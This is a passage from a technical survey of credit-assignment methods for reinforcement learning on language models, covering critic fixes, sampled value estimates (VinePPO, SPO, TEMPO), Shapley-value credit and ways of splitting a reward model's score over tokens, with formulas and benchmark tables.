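| None | 60% |
| Critic pretraining | 11% |
| Separate λ for critic and policy | 33% |
| Length-adaptive λ | 45% |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 46% |
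| Equal weight for every token in the batch | 53% |
| Extra imitation of correct responses | 54% |
| 16 responses per prompt instead of one | 55% |

The three largest drops in VAPO's score came from removing fixes to the critic. The critic doesn't account for all of VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO, though. VAPO also has an imitation term, which DAPO lacks, and without that term the lead shrinks to four points. One of the main advantages of a critic is that training can use fewer responses per prompt, but VAPO still samples 16 to get its best result.

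### Best Practice Critic Optimization

Even with these fixes, critics remained fragile. Qi and colleagues looked for the remaining faults by training their 1.5-billion-parameter model on the 1,460 problems it could already solve. A sound method should reach almost full reward on these problems, so falling short would indicate a fault in the optimisation. They made one change at a time and tracked the model's score on the 2025 AIME to see whether improvements carried over to new problems.

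They first replaced PPO's clipping rule with a limit on the change in a token's probability, where μ is the policy that wrote the response:

$$
|\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \mu(a_t \mid s_t)| \le \epsilon
$$

Training was then stable at λ = 1 but not at 0.99. They kept λ at 0.99 for the next few changes as a stress test, because that value exposes the policy to the critic's errors.

The next change put bounds on the predictions. An average of rewards between 0 and 1 must itself lie between 0 and 1, but a critic's output is normally an unrestricted number $z$, and the predictions strayed well outside the range. Qi and colleagues converted the output with

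$$
V = \frac{R_{\max} + R_{\min}}{2} + \frac{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}{\pi}\,\arctan z
$$

The reward then rose to nearly 1 even with λ at 0.99. Training the critic on observed rewards, as in VC-PPO, made learning even faster and steadier.

They also removed advantage normalisation. Many PPO programs subtract the batch's average advantage and divide by its standard deviation. As a policy approaches a perfect score, its advantages and updates should shrink towards zero. The division scales them back up, when much of what remains is noise. The subtraction can also turn a small positive advantage into a negative one. Without normalisation, the training reward was about the same and the AIME score held up better. This limits the case for batch scaling in REINFORCE++. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation resembles a fixed learning rate only while that deviation stays steady, and it falls as the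 policy gets better at its training problems.

Giving the critic the reference answer, which the policy never receives, made training faster and the predictions more accurate. On this small set of problems it also increased overfitting, and the AIME score peaked earlier and then fell. The last change, tested without the reference answer, was VAPO's length-adaptive λ with α = 0.4. With a fixed λ of 0.99, the policy learned the training problems fastest, but its AIME score peaked early and then declined. With λ = 1, the score didn't decline this way, but learning was slower. The adaptive λ kept much of the speed of 0.99 with less overfitting. SAO, a method for training agents, also adapts λ to length.

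The two values of α differ more than they seem to. For a response of 8,192 tokens, the settings in use work out as follows:

| Setting | λ | Weight of the final reward at the first token | Distance from the end at which the weight halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 0.95 | almost 0 | 14 tokens |
| VAPO, α = 0.05 | 0.9976 | 0.000000002 | 280 tokens |
| Qi and colleagues, α = 0.4 | 0.9997 | 0.08 | 2,300 tokens |
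| Venkatraman and colleagues' trial | 0.99989 | 0.40 | 6,200 tokens |
| No bootstrapping | 1 | 1 | never |

In that trial on reasoning puzzles, Venkatraman and colleagues found that lowering λ from 1 to 0.99989 clearly improved the reward. They note that several earlier studies, including VinePPO's, compared λ = 1 only with much lower values, at which the final reward almost vanishes over a long response. DeepSeek-R1's developers reported results only for λ = 0.95 and λ = 1. Such comparisons can easily miss the values of λ at which a critic helps most.

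For the larger tests, Qi and colleagues compared their recipe with Dr. GRPO, which sampled 16 responses per prompt, and with an older critic recipe that already had observed-reward targets and length-adaptive λ. Both critic recipes sampled one response per prompt. All three methods used the same total number of responses and the new clipping rule. On about 40,300 mathematics problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did better with the new recipe than with either alternative, both in training and on the AIME. Here the reference answer sped up training and also raised the AIME score. Official solutions helped a little too, though only 7,300 of the problems had them. Removing the bounds on predictions slowed learning and lowered the AIME score, while restoring normalisation made little difference.

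With two 30-billion-parameter models, the new recipe beat Dr. GRPO on one and matched it on the other. With one of these models, the older critic recipe stopped improving on the AIME after 100 steps. On open-ended prompts that a judge model graded against rubrics, the new recipe learned faster than Dr. GRPO, which eventually caught up. Giving the critic the rubric made its predictions more accurate but did not improve the policy. All these comparisons match the number of responses but leave out the compute used to train the critic, so they don't show that using a critic takes less compute overall. Wei and colleagues' trials suggest that the outcome also depends on batch size.

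### Is the critic or the update to blame?

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unlocking the Critic* that the instability comes from how trainers update the policy. When they took between 2 and 16 gradient steps on each batch, the policy either lost nearly all its randomness or became steadily more random. With one step per batch, PPO trained stably for hundreds of steps. This fits other evidence that repeated updates and clipping cause some of the failures people blame on critics.

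It can't be the whole explanation, because Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, also took one policy step per batch and still saw PPO collapse. They found two faults in how the critic learned. One involved responses that hit the length limit, which trainers often discard because the reward for an unfinished answer is noisy. Suppose that half of the responses to a prompt hit the limit and score 0, while the rest average 0.6. A critic trained on all of them predicts 0.3, so finished responses get an average advantage of +0.3 and the policy learns to finish. A critic trained only on the finished responses predicts 0.6, so their average advantage is zero and nothing pushes the policy towards finishing. When Zhou and colleagues discarded unfinished responses from both policy and critic training, the average reward of finished responses rose, but almost all responses eventually hit the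 limit. They recommend discarding unfinished responses only from the policy's updates.

The other fault is that some prompts have much more variable rewards than others. For a simple critic, the expected squared size of the training gradient is proportional to

$$
\left(V(s) - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s]\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(R \mid s)
$$

As the predictions improve, the first term shrinks relative to the noise in the second, so the prompts with the most variable rewards dominate the critic's updates. EasyPPO divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards. This leaves the correct prediction for every prompt unchanged, whereas GRPO's similar division changes what the policy maximises. EasyPPO also splits each batch into four smaller ones for the critic, so that an extreme gradient distorts fewer other gradients.

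EasyPPO's best scores were above PPO's by 1.9 points on the programming task, 1.5 on mathematics and 3.7 on search. Every other method, including VAPO without its imitation term, collapsed on at least one task. Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison on the programming task with three random seeds. None of the EasyPPO runs collapsed, but two of the three runs of the strongest competing method did. The evidence for stability is therefore better than the evidence for higher scores, most of which came from single runs. EasyPPO needs 16 or 32 responses per prompt to estimate the standard deviations, so it lacks the efficiency of training on one.

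### Measuring a critic's accuracy

The usual measure of a critic's accuracy is explained variance:

$$
\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R - V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}
$$

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect critic, 0 for a constant prediction, and negative for a critic whose errors vary more than the rewards. At λ = 1 the advantage is $R - V$, so explained variance is the share of the rewards' variance that the critic removes from the advantages.

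Explained variance can mislead if the trainer compares the critic's predictions with the wrong target. When Qi and colleagues measured it against bootstrapped targets, which contained the critic's own earlier predictions, it approached 1 even though training was unstable. Measuring it against the observed reward gave a more sensible figure. A high value can also come too late to be useful. In one of Zhou and colleagues' comparison runs, explained variance approached 1 only after the policy had collapsed.

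Part of any critic's explained variance comes from predicting which problems are hard, which a group average also reflects. In *Unlocking the Critic*, the critic's explained variance rose from −32 to about 0.55 after 800 training steps. Across nine points in training, explained variance correlated strongly (0.91) with how well the critic distinguished correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem. By the end of a response, the critic ranked a correct attempt above an incorrect one about 84% of the time. Early in a response, its ranking was close to chance, even though it already predicted which problems the policy was likely to solve. For early tokens, this critic therefore offered little more than a group average would.

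It also predicted lower values for longer responses, even among responses to the same problem with the same outcome. As a baseline at λ = 1, such a critic only adds noise, but at lower values of λ, its length bias can affect what the policy learns.

### Giving the critic the reference answer

The critic's only job is to help with training, so it can use information that the policy will not have. Venkatraman and colleagues call this a privileged value function. Suppose that the critic receives extra information $z$ that, given the text so far, is independent of the next token. The earlier proof that a baseline adds no bias then still holds, because the expectation splits into two factors and the second is zero:

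$$
\mathbb{E}\left[b(s,z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \mid s\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[b(s,z) \mid s\right]\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \mid s\right] = 0
$$

A reference answer meets this condition because it existed before the policy wrote anything. A grading rubric and the other responses to the same prompt, along with their rewards, also meet it. The critic must not receive later tokens of the response it is assessing, the reward for that response, or any later feedback on it, such as a compiler's error message. A critic that received the reward could predict it perfectly, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

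This guarantee applies at λ = 1, where the prediction is only a baseline. It doesn't cover Qi and colleagues' larger tests with reference answers, which used a lower λ.

An ideal critic would not need the answer as an input, because the prompt already determines it, but a real critic may be unable to work it out. For example, to judge whether a half-filled Sudoku grid can lead to a solution, the critic would have to solve much of the puzzle.

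Venkatraman and colleagues ran four experiments with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They set λ to 1 throughout, so the extra information could affect the policy only by reducing noise.

| Task | Extra information | Responses per prompt | Effect of the extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated reasoning puzzles | correct answer | 1 | the ordinary critic levelled off earlier |
| Generated reasoning puzzles | correct answer | 8 | a small gain, with both critics ahead of the group average |
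| Predicting a program's input or output | the other responses and their rewards | 4 | the critic went from slightly behind the group average to ahead of it |
| Sudoku, one cell per turn | solved grid | 4 | the largest gain |

The privileged critic gave the best reward in all four tasks, though with only two or three random seeds per task. It also explained more of the variance in every task, and the tasks where explained variance improved most had the largest gain in reward. The two critics can be compared fairly because they used the same hardware. Comparing them with the group average is less fair, because each critic needed two extra machines with eight GPUs apiece, which doubled the hardware for the puzzles.

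### Deciding how much to rely on the critic

A new critic predicts badly, and even a good one can fall behind as the policy changes. TETHER, the second method in Venkatraman and colleagues' paper, mixes the critic's prediction with the average reward of the other responses to the prompt, $b^{\text{LOO}}$:

$$
b_t = (1-\rho)\,b^{\text{LOO}} + \rho\,V(s_t)
$$

In the running example, the other responses to the prompt average 0.67, and the critic predicts 0.2 just before the third step. With ρ = 0.5, the baseline there is 0.43, so the third step gets −0.43. Training starts with ρ = 0. After each batch, TETHER finds the ρ whose baseline would have predicted the batch's rewards with the smallest squared error, and moves the current ρ slightly towards it. The updated ρ is used only from the next batch on, because a baseline fitted to a response's own reward would bias the gradient.

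In a second set of experiments, TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks. It also beat the group average on the reasoning puzzles and formal proofs, matched it on the program task, and fell short of it on Sudoku. ρ also rose highest on Sudoku, so the critic became a relatively good predictor there, yet the policy trained with the critic alone did worst. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that a poor critic early in training does damage that later accuracy can't undo. Another possible reason is that TETHER treats all prediction errors alike, although errors at tokens with large gradients add more noise to the update.

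A related method, EVPO, uses the critic if its explained variance on the batch is positive and the group average otherwise. The best mixture of the two would predict at least as well as either one alone given unlimited data, but a simple switch may be more reliable than an estimated ρ when batches are small.

In *Trust the Critic More*, Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026) rely much more heavily on the critic. Their method, AC2, starts from a partly written response and samples 16 continuations of up to 10,000 tokens each. It uses the critic's prediction at the end of each continuation in place of the reward. A continuation's advantage is its prediction minus the average of the 16. This is λ = 0 with each chunk of up to 10,000 tokens treated as a single action. Most continuations can stop before the response is complete, which saves a lot of computation when a full response can run to 50,000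 tokens.

AC2 does this only for problems that the policy has solved at least once and on which the critic's last measured error was small. For other problems, it runs every continuation to the end and uses the actual rewards. It also gives the critic a correct solution from an earlier attempt when it has one. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with AC2 to write olympiad proofs passed GRPO's best score of 18.5% with 40% of the computation for generating text, and later reached 20.6%.

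The safeguards were necessary. When Wen and colleagues dropped the check on each problem, the score fell from 13.6% to 13.1% in ten steps, while a comparable run with the check reached 15.3%. With chunks of 2,000 tokens, the score peaked at 16.6% and then dropped to 13.6%. Even in the successful run, the critic's advantages had a correlation of only 0.39 with advantages measured by running the same continuations to the end, partly because the final rewards are noisy. The check also requires returning to the same problems many times, so AC2 in its present form doesn't suit training that uses each problem only once.

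## Estimating credit by re-running the model from intermediate points

A trainer can have the policy finish a half-written response several times and count the successes, instead of predicting how the response will turn out. The trainer can restart a language model from any point because its state is only text, whereas a robot can't easily return to the exact situation it was in earlier. Zhang warns, however, that re-entering the text may not restore exactly the same internal state. Researchers also use these counts to label training data for process reward models, but the methods below use them directly to set advantages.

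### VinePPO

VinePPO keeps PPO's update but replaces the critic with sampling. It treats each response as follows:

1. Cut the response into reasoning steps with simple rules, such as a cut at every line break.
2. From each cut, have the current policy write $K$ new continuations, normally nine.
3. Score the continuations with the verifier and average their rewards. This average is the estimated value at the cut.
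4. Subtract the estimate at the start of each step from the estimate at its end, and give the result to every token in the step.

If $s_k$ is the text before step $k$ and $R_j$ is the reward of continuation $j$, then

$$
\hat V(s_k) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} R_j, \qquad \hat A_k = \hat V(s_{k+1}) - \hat V(s_k)
$$

For the last step, the response's actual reward replaces $\hat V(s_{k+1})$. Zhang's survey instead defines the advantage as the response's own reward minus $\hat V(s_k)$. That would be PPO at λ = 1 with a sampled baseline, and no step in a failed response could get positive credit. When the advantage is the difference between successive value estimates, a sound step can gain probability even if the response fails.

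In the running example, the true value after the second step is 0.2. With nine continuations, the estimate there has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8/9} \approx 0.13$. The first two steps depend on two such estimates each, so their errors are larger:

| | True advantage | Standard error with K = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | +0.1 | 0.23 |
| Step 2 | −0.4 | 0.21 |
| Step 3 | −0.2 | 0.13 |

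The damaging second step will nearly always get a negative advantage, but the sound first step will also get one about a quarter of the time. Nine continuations are therefore enough to find large mistakes but not to judge small improvements. Unlike a critic's errors, these sampling errors are independent from one response to the next and average out over training.

### Testing critics against sampled values

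The VinePPO paper also used sampling to check the accuracy of PPO's critic. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model trained on MATH, it ran 256 continuations from each reasoning step and treated their average reward as the true value. It counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of that value. The critic's accuracy started low and slowly rose to 65%, while VinePPO's estimates were correct 70 to 90% of the time throughout training.

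We can learn little from this gap about the hardest cases. Nine continuations can only give multiples of one ninth, so when the true value is 0.5, the nearest estimates are 0.44 and 0.56, and both count as wrong. VinePPO scored 70 to 90% only because most of the values were close to 0 or 1, where a few continuations nearly always have the same outcome.

A second test revealed a more serious weakness in the critic. It sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave its highest prediction to the best one. For most of training, the critic did little better than the 20% expected by chance, while VinePPO usually picked the best step. The critic's errors also grew towards the end of a response, while VinePPO's shrank. The VinePPO paper suggests that the critic can rely on memory for early steps because they resemble the training data, but that later steps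 vary too much for this to work.

This critic nevertheless had an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9, which it could reach largely by recognising hard problems. The experiment predates VC-PPO and Qi and colleagues' recipe, so it doesn't show how well a critic trained with their fixes would rank steps.

### Results and the cost of sampling

VinePPO had the highest accuracy in all four of its developers' main comparisons:

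| Model and problems | GRPO | PPO | VinePPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B, GSM8K | 44.6% | 50.1% | 53.4% |
| RhoMath 1.1B, MATH | 17.8% | 18.1% | 23.0% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | 74.8% | 78.9% | 80.1% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH | 36.4% | 42.8% | 46.0% |

Each method trained on 64 responses per problem in total, but this count excludes VinePPO's many extra continuations. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an average of about eight steps per MATH solution. If the steps are equally long, nine continuations from each of the seven boundaries between steps contain about 31 times as many tokens as the response itself.

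The extra time was much smaller than that because the trainer doesn't compute gradients for the continuations, and modern software generates many of them at once, at up to 5,000 tokens a second on one GPU for a 7-billion-parameter model. Each VinePPO training step took up to twice as long as a PPO step with the larger model and up to five times as long with the smaller one. But VinePPO doesn't store or train a critic, which takes 112 GB of memory for a 7-billion-parameter model. On the same hardware, it reached PPO's best MATH score 1.5 times as fast with the larger model and 3 times as fast with the smaller one, even though the developers had tuned the settings for PPO.

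With the small model on MATH, sampling more continuations from each intermediate point raised accuracy from 19.9% with one continuation to 21.2% with three and 23.0% with nine. Accuracy also rose faster per hour with more continuations, despite the extra sampling. Even one continuation, which can only give an estimate of 0 or 1, gave higher accuracy than the trained critic (18.1%).

All this holds for short solutions. A longer response has more cuts, and the continuations from each cut are also longer, so the number of extra tokens grows with the square of the length. For a response of 10,000 tokens with a cut every 100, nine continuations per cut would add about 4.5 million tokens. Guo and colleagues left VinePPO out of their experiments on long reasoning because they considered it impractical.

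### Cutting in fewer places

Many of VinePPO's cuts are wasted, because the policy was almost certain to write what it wrote. If it chose a token with probability $\pi$, let $V'$ be the value after that token and $V_{\text{other}}$ the average value after the alternatives. The value before the token is $\pi V' + (1-\pi)V_{\text{other}}$, so choosing it changed the value by

$$
V' - V = (1-\pi)(V' - V_{\text{other}})
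$$

If rewards are between 0 and 1, a token with probability $\pi$ can change the expected reward by at most $1-\pi$. For example, a token with probability 0.99 can change the chance of success by at most one percentage point.

Guo and colleagues use this idea in their method, SPO. They mark every token with a probability below 0.9 and end a segment after every five marked tokens, even mid-sentence. In their example, the policy multiplies the price of a maple tree by the number of pine trees, and the first digit of the wrong number is marked. The next line has no marked tokens, so sampling at both ends of it, as VinePPO would, would provide almost no information.

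SPO estimates the value at each boundary from nine continuations, as VinePPO does. It then applies a segment's advantage only to the marked tokens, a restriction that Guo and colleagues call a probability mask. They tested the mask separately on GSM8K with the 1.1-billion-parameter RhoMath model:

| | Update all tokens | Update only tokens below 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| SPO | 55.0% | 56.7% |

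SPO with the mask beats ordinary GRPO by 11 points. Adding only the mask to GRPO raises its score by nearly 8 points with no extra continuations, which puts it level with VinePPO's 53.4%. When both methods use the mask, SPO's finer credit assignment adds 3 points. Part of what looks like better credit assignment may come from excluding near-certain tokens from the update, which Guo and colleagues think also reduces overfitting.

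In SPO, cutting segments after every two marked tokens worked only slightly better than cutting after every five, while cutting after every hundred was much worse. With a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, SPO roughly matched VinePPO using far fewer segments.

Restarting from a single point takes even less compute. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), from Meta, compares two ways to choose that point. One picks a reasoning step at random. In the other, called SRPO, the policy reads its own failed response, identifies the step that went wrong and writes several new continuations from there. SRPO consistently beat both GRPO and random restarts. The paper also proves an advantage over random restarts, but the proof assumes an oracle that finds the points where the policy can improve. A real policy has to find those points itself and may miss the kinds of mistakes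 it doesn't understand.

### Reusing the continuations in a tree

VinePPO discards its continuations after counting the successes. Guo and colleagues developed SPO-tree for longer reasoning, and it also trains on its own continuations. The policy writes six openings of 600 tokens, continues each in six ways for another 600 tokens, and finishes each of those in six ways, giving 216 complete responses. The value at each branching point is the average over its branches, and a segment's advantage is its value minus the average value of all the segments that start from the same point.

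Sharing openings between responses saves tokens. If every response were 2,000 tokens long, the tree would need about 198,000 tokens, compared with 432,000 for 216 separate responses. But training on 216 responses to one problem can make the policy overfit to that problem, so SPO-tree spreads them over eight rounds of training. By the later rounds, the policy has changed since it generated the responses.

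Guo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on MATH, first with a limit of 2,000 tokens and then 4,000. At the first limit, SPO-tree stayed ahead of GRPO throughout training for the same elapsed time. They then tested the trained models on 500 MATH problems with different limits:

| Limit in the test | Before training | GRPO | SPO-tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
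| 4,000 tokens | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32,000 tokens | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

When the models have enough tokens to finish their answers, SPO-tree's lead shrinks from about 12 points to less than 1. SPO-tree mainly taught the model to reach the answer in fewer tokens, which is useful but different from solving harder problems. Other researchers trained DeepScaleR from the same starting model, using GRPO, more data and training limits of up to 24,000 tokens. It scored 53.8% at the shortest test limit and 87.8% at the longest.

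Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, get a tree without any extra sampling. Their method, TEMPO, takes an ordinary GRPO group and looks for responses that begin with the same tokens. The value of a shared opening is the average reward of the responses that contain it. For response $i$, the advantage at token $t$ is

$$
\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{(R_i - \bar R) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)}{\sigma}
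$$

The first part is GRPO's advantage, and the rest is zero except where responses diverge. Suppose that the failed response in the running example shares its first step with one successful response, and that the other two responses begin differently. The shared opening has a value of 0.5. At the token where the two responses diverge, the failed response's value drops to 0, so that token gets an advantage of −2, while the failed response's other tokens get GRPO's −1. TEMPO penalises the start of the bad second step more heavily, but it still penalises the sound first step.

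The extra terms along any response add up to $R_i - \bar R$, because the value starts at the group's average reward and ends at the response's own reward. TEMPO therefore gives every token the usual advantage and divides this sum among the tokens where responses split. Once a response no longer shares its preceding text with any other response, TEMPO can't detect later mistakes in it. Tran and colleagues confirm that TEMPO behaves much like GRPO when responses share little text.

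With groups of six and responses of up to 1,024 tokens, they report these scores:

| Model and test | PPO | GRPO | TEMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 81.6% | 82.4% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 87.4% | 87.6% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, medical exam questions | 52.9% | 56.2% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, medical exam questions | 72.0% | 76.1% | 79.2% |

With TEMPO, the 4-billion-parameter model reached GRPO's best score 1.4 times faster in mathematics and 1.6 times faster in medicine. The size of the gain in score is less certain than it appears from the table. When Tran and colleagues varied the group size from three to nine with the smaller model on MATH, TEMPO led GRPO by only about 0.5 to 2 points, compared with 4.6 in the main results.

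### Shapley values

The methods so far credit a step with the change in expected reward at the moment the policy writes it. If two steps are only useful together, the second one gets most of the credit. The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, instead averages a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could have been added. With $N$ steps, and $v(S)$ as the score of a subset $S$ of them, the credit for step $i$ is

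$$
\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]
$$

A hypothetical answer has two steps, A and B. A alone scores 0.2, B alone scores 0.4, and together they score 1. If A comes first, it adds 0.2 and B adds 0.8. If B comes first, it adds 0.4 and A adds 0.6. Averaging over the two orders gives A a credit of 0.4 and B a credit of 0.6. A third step that never changes any score would get zero credit. The credits always add up to the score of the full answer.

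Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, apply this to responses that a reward model scores, using tokens, phrases or sentences as the units. To score a subset, they blank out the other units and run the reward model on what remains. Scoring every subset of ten units would take 1,024 runs, so they use the Owen value, an approximation that groups neighbouring units and treats distant groups as single blocks. The number of runs then grows with the square of the number of units. *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same approximation to train search and recommendation models.

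Each unit's credit becomes a reward at its last token. Since the total is unchanged, Cao and colleagues can prove that the best possible policy is also unchanged. That doesn't guarantee that each update moves the policy in the right direction, because PPO counts only the rewards that come after a token, while a unit's Shapley credit also depends on text written later. Suppose the policy follows A with a useless step instead of B. The total falls by 0.8, from 1 to 0.2, but the second step's own credit falls by only 0.6. The other 0.2 comes out of A's reward, which PPO ignores when it updates the second step.

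In experiments with five random seeds, SCAR earned a higher average reward than ordinary PPO on three tasks: 9.27 versus 6.86 for film reviews by GPT-2 small, 4.35 versus 1.60 for summaries by a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, and 7.31 versus 6.93 for instruction following by a 7-billion-parameter model. These scores come from the same reward models that guided the training, so comparisons by separate judge models are better evidence of a real improvement. The judges preferred SCAR's responses to PPO's in 61.2% of comparisons for summaries and 56.3% for instructions.

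SCAR's compute efficiency depends on the units of text it assigns credit to. On summaries, SCAR with single tokens gained less reward per GPU-hour than a method that splits the score by the reward model's attention weights. With phrases, it reached a higher reward than the alternatives in the same GPU time, though this comparison used only one run per method.

SCAR needs a reward model that can score a text with parts missing. An answer matcher can't do that, because it checks only the final answer. Cao and colleagues note that ideally the policy would keep the chosen units and rewrite the rest, but this would require the extra sampling that SCAR avoids.

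*SSVPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies Shapley credit to mathematical reasoning by rearranging a solution's steps into alternative chains and measuring what each step contributes. Steps with zero credit are candidates for removal. Across seven benchmarks, SSVPO beat GRPO, DAPO, VinePPO and SPO, with accuracy gains of up to 11.6% and up to 18.1% fewer tokens. Rearranging steps makes more sense for independent calculations than for a proof in which each line uses the one before.

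*SAVOIR* (2026) combines Shapley values with sampled continuations and also tests each alone. The baseline uses a language model to decide how much credit each utterance deserves. On difficult social dialogue, valuing utterances by sampled continuations raised the score for achieving the speaker's goal by 3.1% over this baseline, using Shapley values to divide the final outcome among utterances raised it by 4.2%, and doing both raised it by 7.5%.

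## Spreading one score over the tokens of a response

Running a policy or a reward model many times gives finer credit but takes a lot of compute. Reusing information that the models already produce takes less. A reward model's score depends on some parts of a response more than others, and its attention weights and its scores for unfinished text partly reflect which parts matter. The policy's token probabilities also shift when it is given the correct answer. Researchers have turned each of these signals into token-level credit without collecting labels or sampling extra continuations, but none of the signals measures credit directly. Zhang classifies ratios of policy probabilities as proxies unless someone has checked them against what happens when the policy continues from the same point.

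### Potential-based shaping

Careless token rewards can change which policy is best. If a trainer adds a bonus for every line that looks like progress, the policy may earn more by padding its answer with such lines than by finishing it. Potential-based shaping adds token rewards without this risk. The trainer chooses a function Φ of the text so far, called a potential, sets it to zero for finished responses, and changes each token's reward to

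$$
r'_t = r_t + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)
$$

Over a whole response, each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain:

$$
\sum_{t=1}^{T} r'_t = R + \Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1) = R - \Phi(x)
$$

The policy doesn't choose the prompt $x$, so shaping changes every policy's expected reward by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) credits this result to a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues.

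The same cancellation limits what shaping can do. The rewards from token $t$ onward add up to $R - \Phi(s_t)$, so at λ = 1 the potential is just another baseline. If a trainer compares only the total rewards of responses to the same prompt, shaping has no effect at all, because $\Phi(x)$ is the same for the whole group. At lower values of λ, the residual for any token before the last becomes

$$
\delta'_t = \left[V(s_{t+1}) + \Phi(s_{t+1})\right] - \left[V(s_t) + \Phi(s_t)\right]
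$$

This is the residual of an ordinary critic that predicts $V + \Phi$. A good potential therefore gives the critic a better starting estimate, but it can't correct a wrong score.

Some methods, including SCAR, ensure only that the token rewards add up to the original score. *RREDCoT* (2026) calls this weaker condition return-equivalence, and it is enough to leave the best policy unchanged.

### Splitting a reward model's score

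Two methods from 2024 split a reward model's score over the tokens of a response. They predate the current work on long reasoning, and their developers tested them mainly on reviews, summaries and short answers.

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the reward model's attention. Let $\alpha_t$ be the weight that its last layer puts on token $t$ when it predicts the score, averaged over the layer's attention heads and scaled so that the weights add up to 1. Their method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), gives token $t$ the reward

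$$
r_t = \beta\,\alpha_t R + (1-\beta)\,R\;\mathbf{1}[t = T]
$$

Here β is the share of the score to spread, and the rest stays on the last token.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, instead ran the reward model's scoring layer at every token and took the differences:

$$
r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{<t})
$$

In an invented example, a three-token response scores 0.8. The attention weights on its tokens are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The reward model scores the prompt alone at 0, and the prompt plus the first one, two and three tokens at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8.

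| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary outcome reward | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| ABC with β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| RED | +0.6 | −0.1 | +0.3 | 0.8 |

Attention weights are never negative, so under ABC every token's reward has the same sign as the score. RED, however, can penalise the second token in a good response. If the reward model's score for the prompt alone were not 0, RED's rewards would add up to 0.8 minus that score.

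RED is potential-based shaping that uses the reward model's score for unfinished text as the potential. Chan and colleagues also offer a shaping proof for ABC, but their potential includes the finished response's score and attention weights, and a potential may depend only on the text so far. ABC still preserves the best policy because it preserves the total reward. The difference does affect single updates. Suppose the policy had chosen a worse third token and the score had dropped from 0.8 to −0.4, with the same attention weights. The third token's reward would fall by the full 1.2 under RED but by only 0.48 under ABC, which would take the rest from the first two tokens' rewards, as happened with SCAR's Shapley credits.

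In Chan and colleagues' experiments, ABC earned the highest average reward during training on all three tasks:

| Task | Score at the end | Score spread evenly | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries, 6-billion-parameter model | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue, 7-billion-parameter model | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

The gain on summaries is within the margin of error. On dialogue, spreading the score evenly gives most of the improvement, even though it adds no information about which tokens mattered. A judge model rated ABC's dialogue responses above ordinary PPO's 69% of the time, but ABC was not compared with even spreading in that test. When Chan and colleagues forced the film reviews to be longer, ordinary PPO often failed, while every method that rewarded each token stayed stable. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving the critic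 earlier rewards to learn from, regardless of which tokens receive them.

Li and colleagues found that ABC did worse than ordinary PPO on question answering, while RED raised the reward on all three base models. They also had GPT-4 compare each trained model with the same model before reinforcement learning:

| Base model | Reward: PPO | Reward: ABC | Reward: RED | GPT-4 wins and losses: PPO | GPT-4 wins and losses: RED |
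|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1.46 | −0.43 | 3.48 | 33.5%, 31.5% | 59.5%, 20.5% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 3.97 | 2.48 | 5.63 | 38.0%, 25.5% | 44.5%, 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.16 | not tested | 4.50 | 28.5%, 22.0% | 33.5%, 28.5% |

RED earned higher reward than PPO, but its answers were clearly better only for the oldest model. With the other two, RED won more comparisons against the starting model than PPO did but also lost more, so its net lead hardly changed. Qwen2.5 improved more clearly on summaries, where its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 61.5% under PPO to 67% under RED and its loss rate fell from 30.5% to 23%.

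RED also still outperformed PPO when Li and colleagues added random noise to the token rewards while keeping their total fixed. This is a mild test, because random noise averages out over many responses. A reward model's errors on unfinished text can be systematic, like the low scores for less complete text that misled the critic in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. RED's critic can learn to correct such errors, but the scores it is trained on have the same fault. Li and colleagues expected little improvement on mathematics or programming without specialised data.

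### Rewards from log-probability ratios

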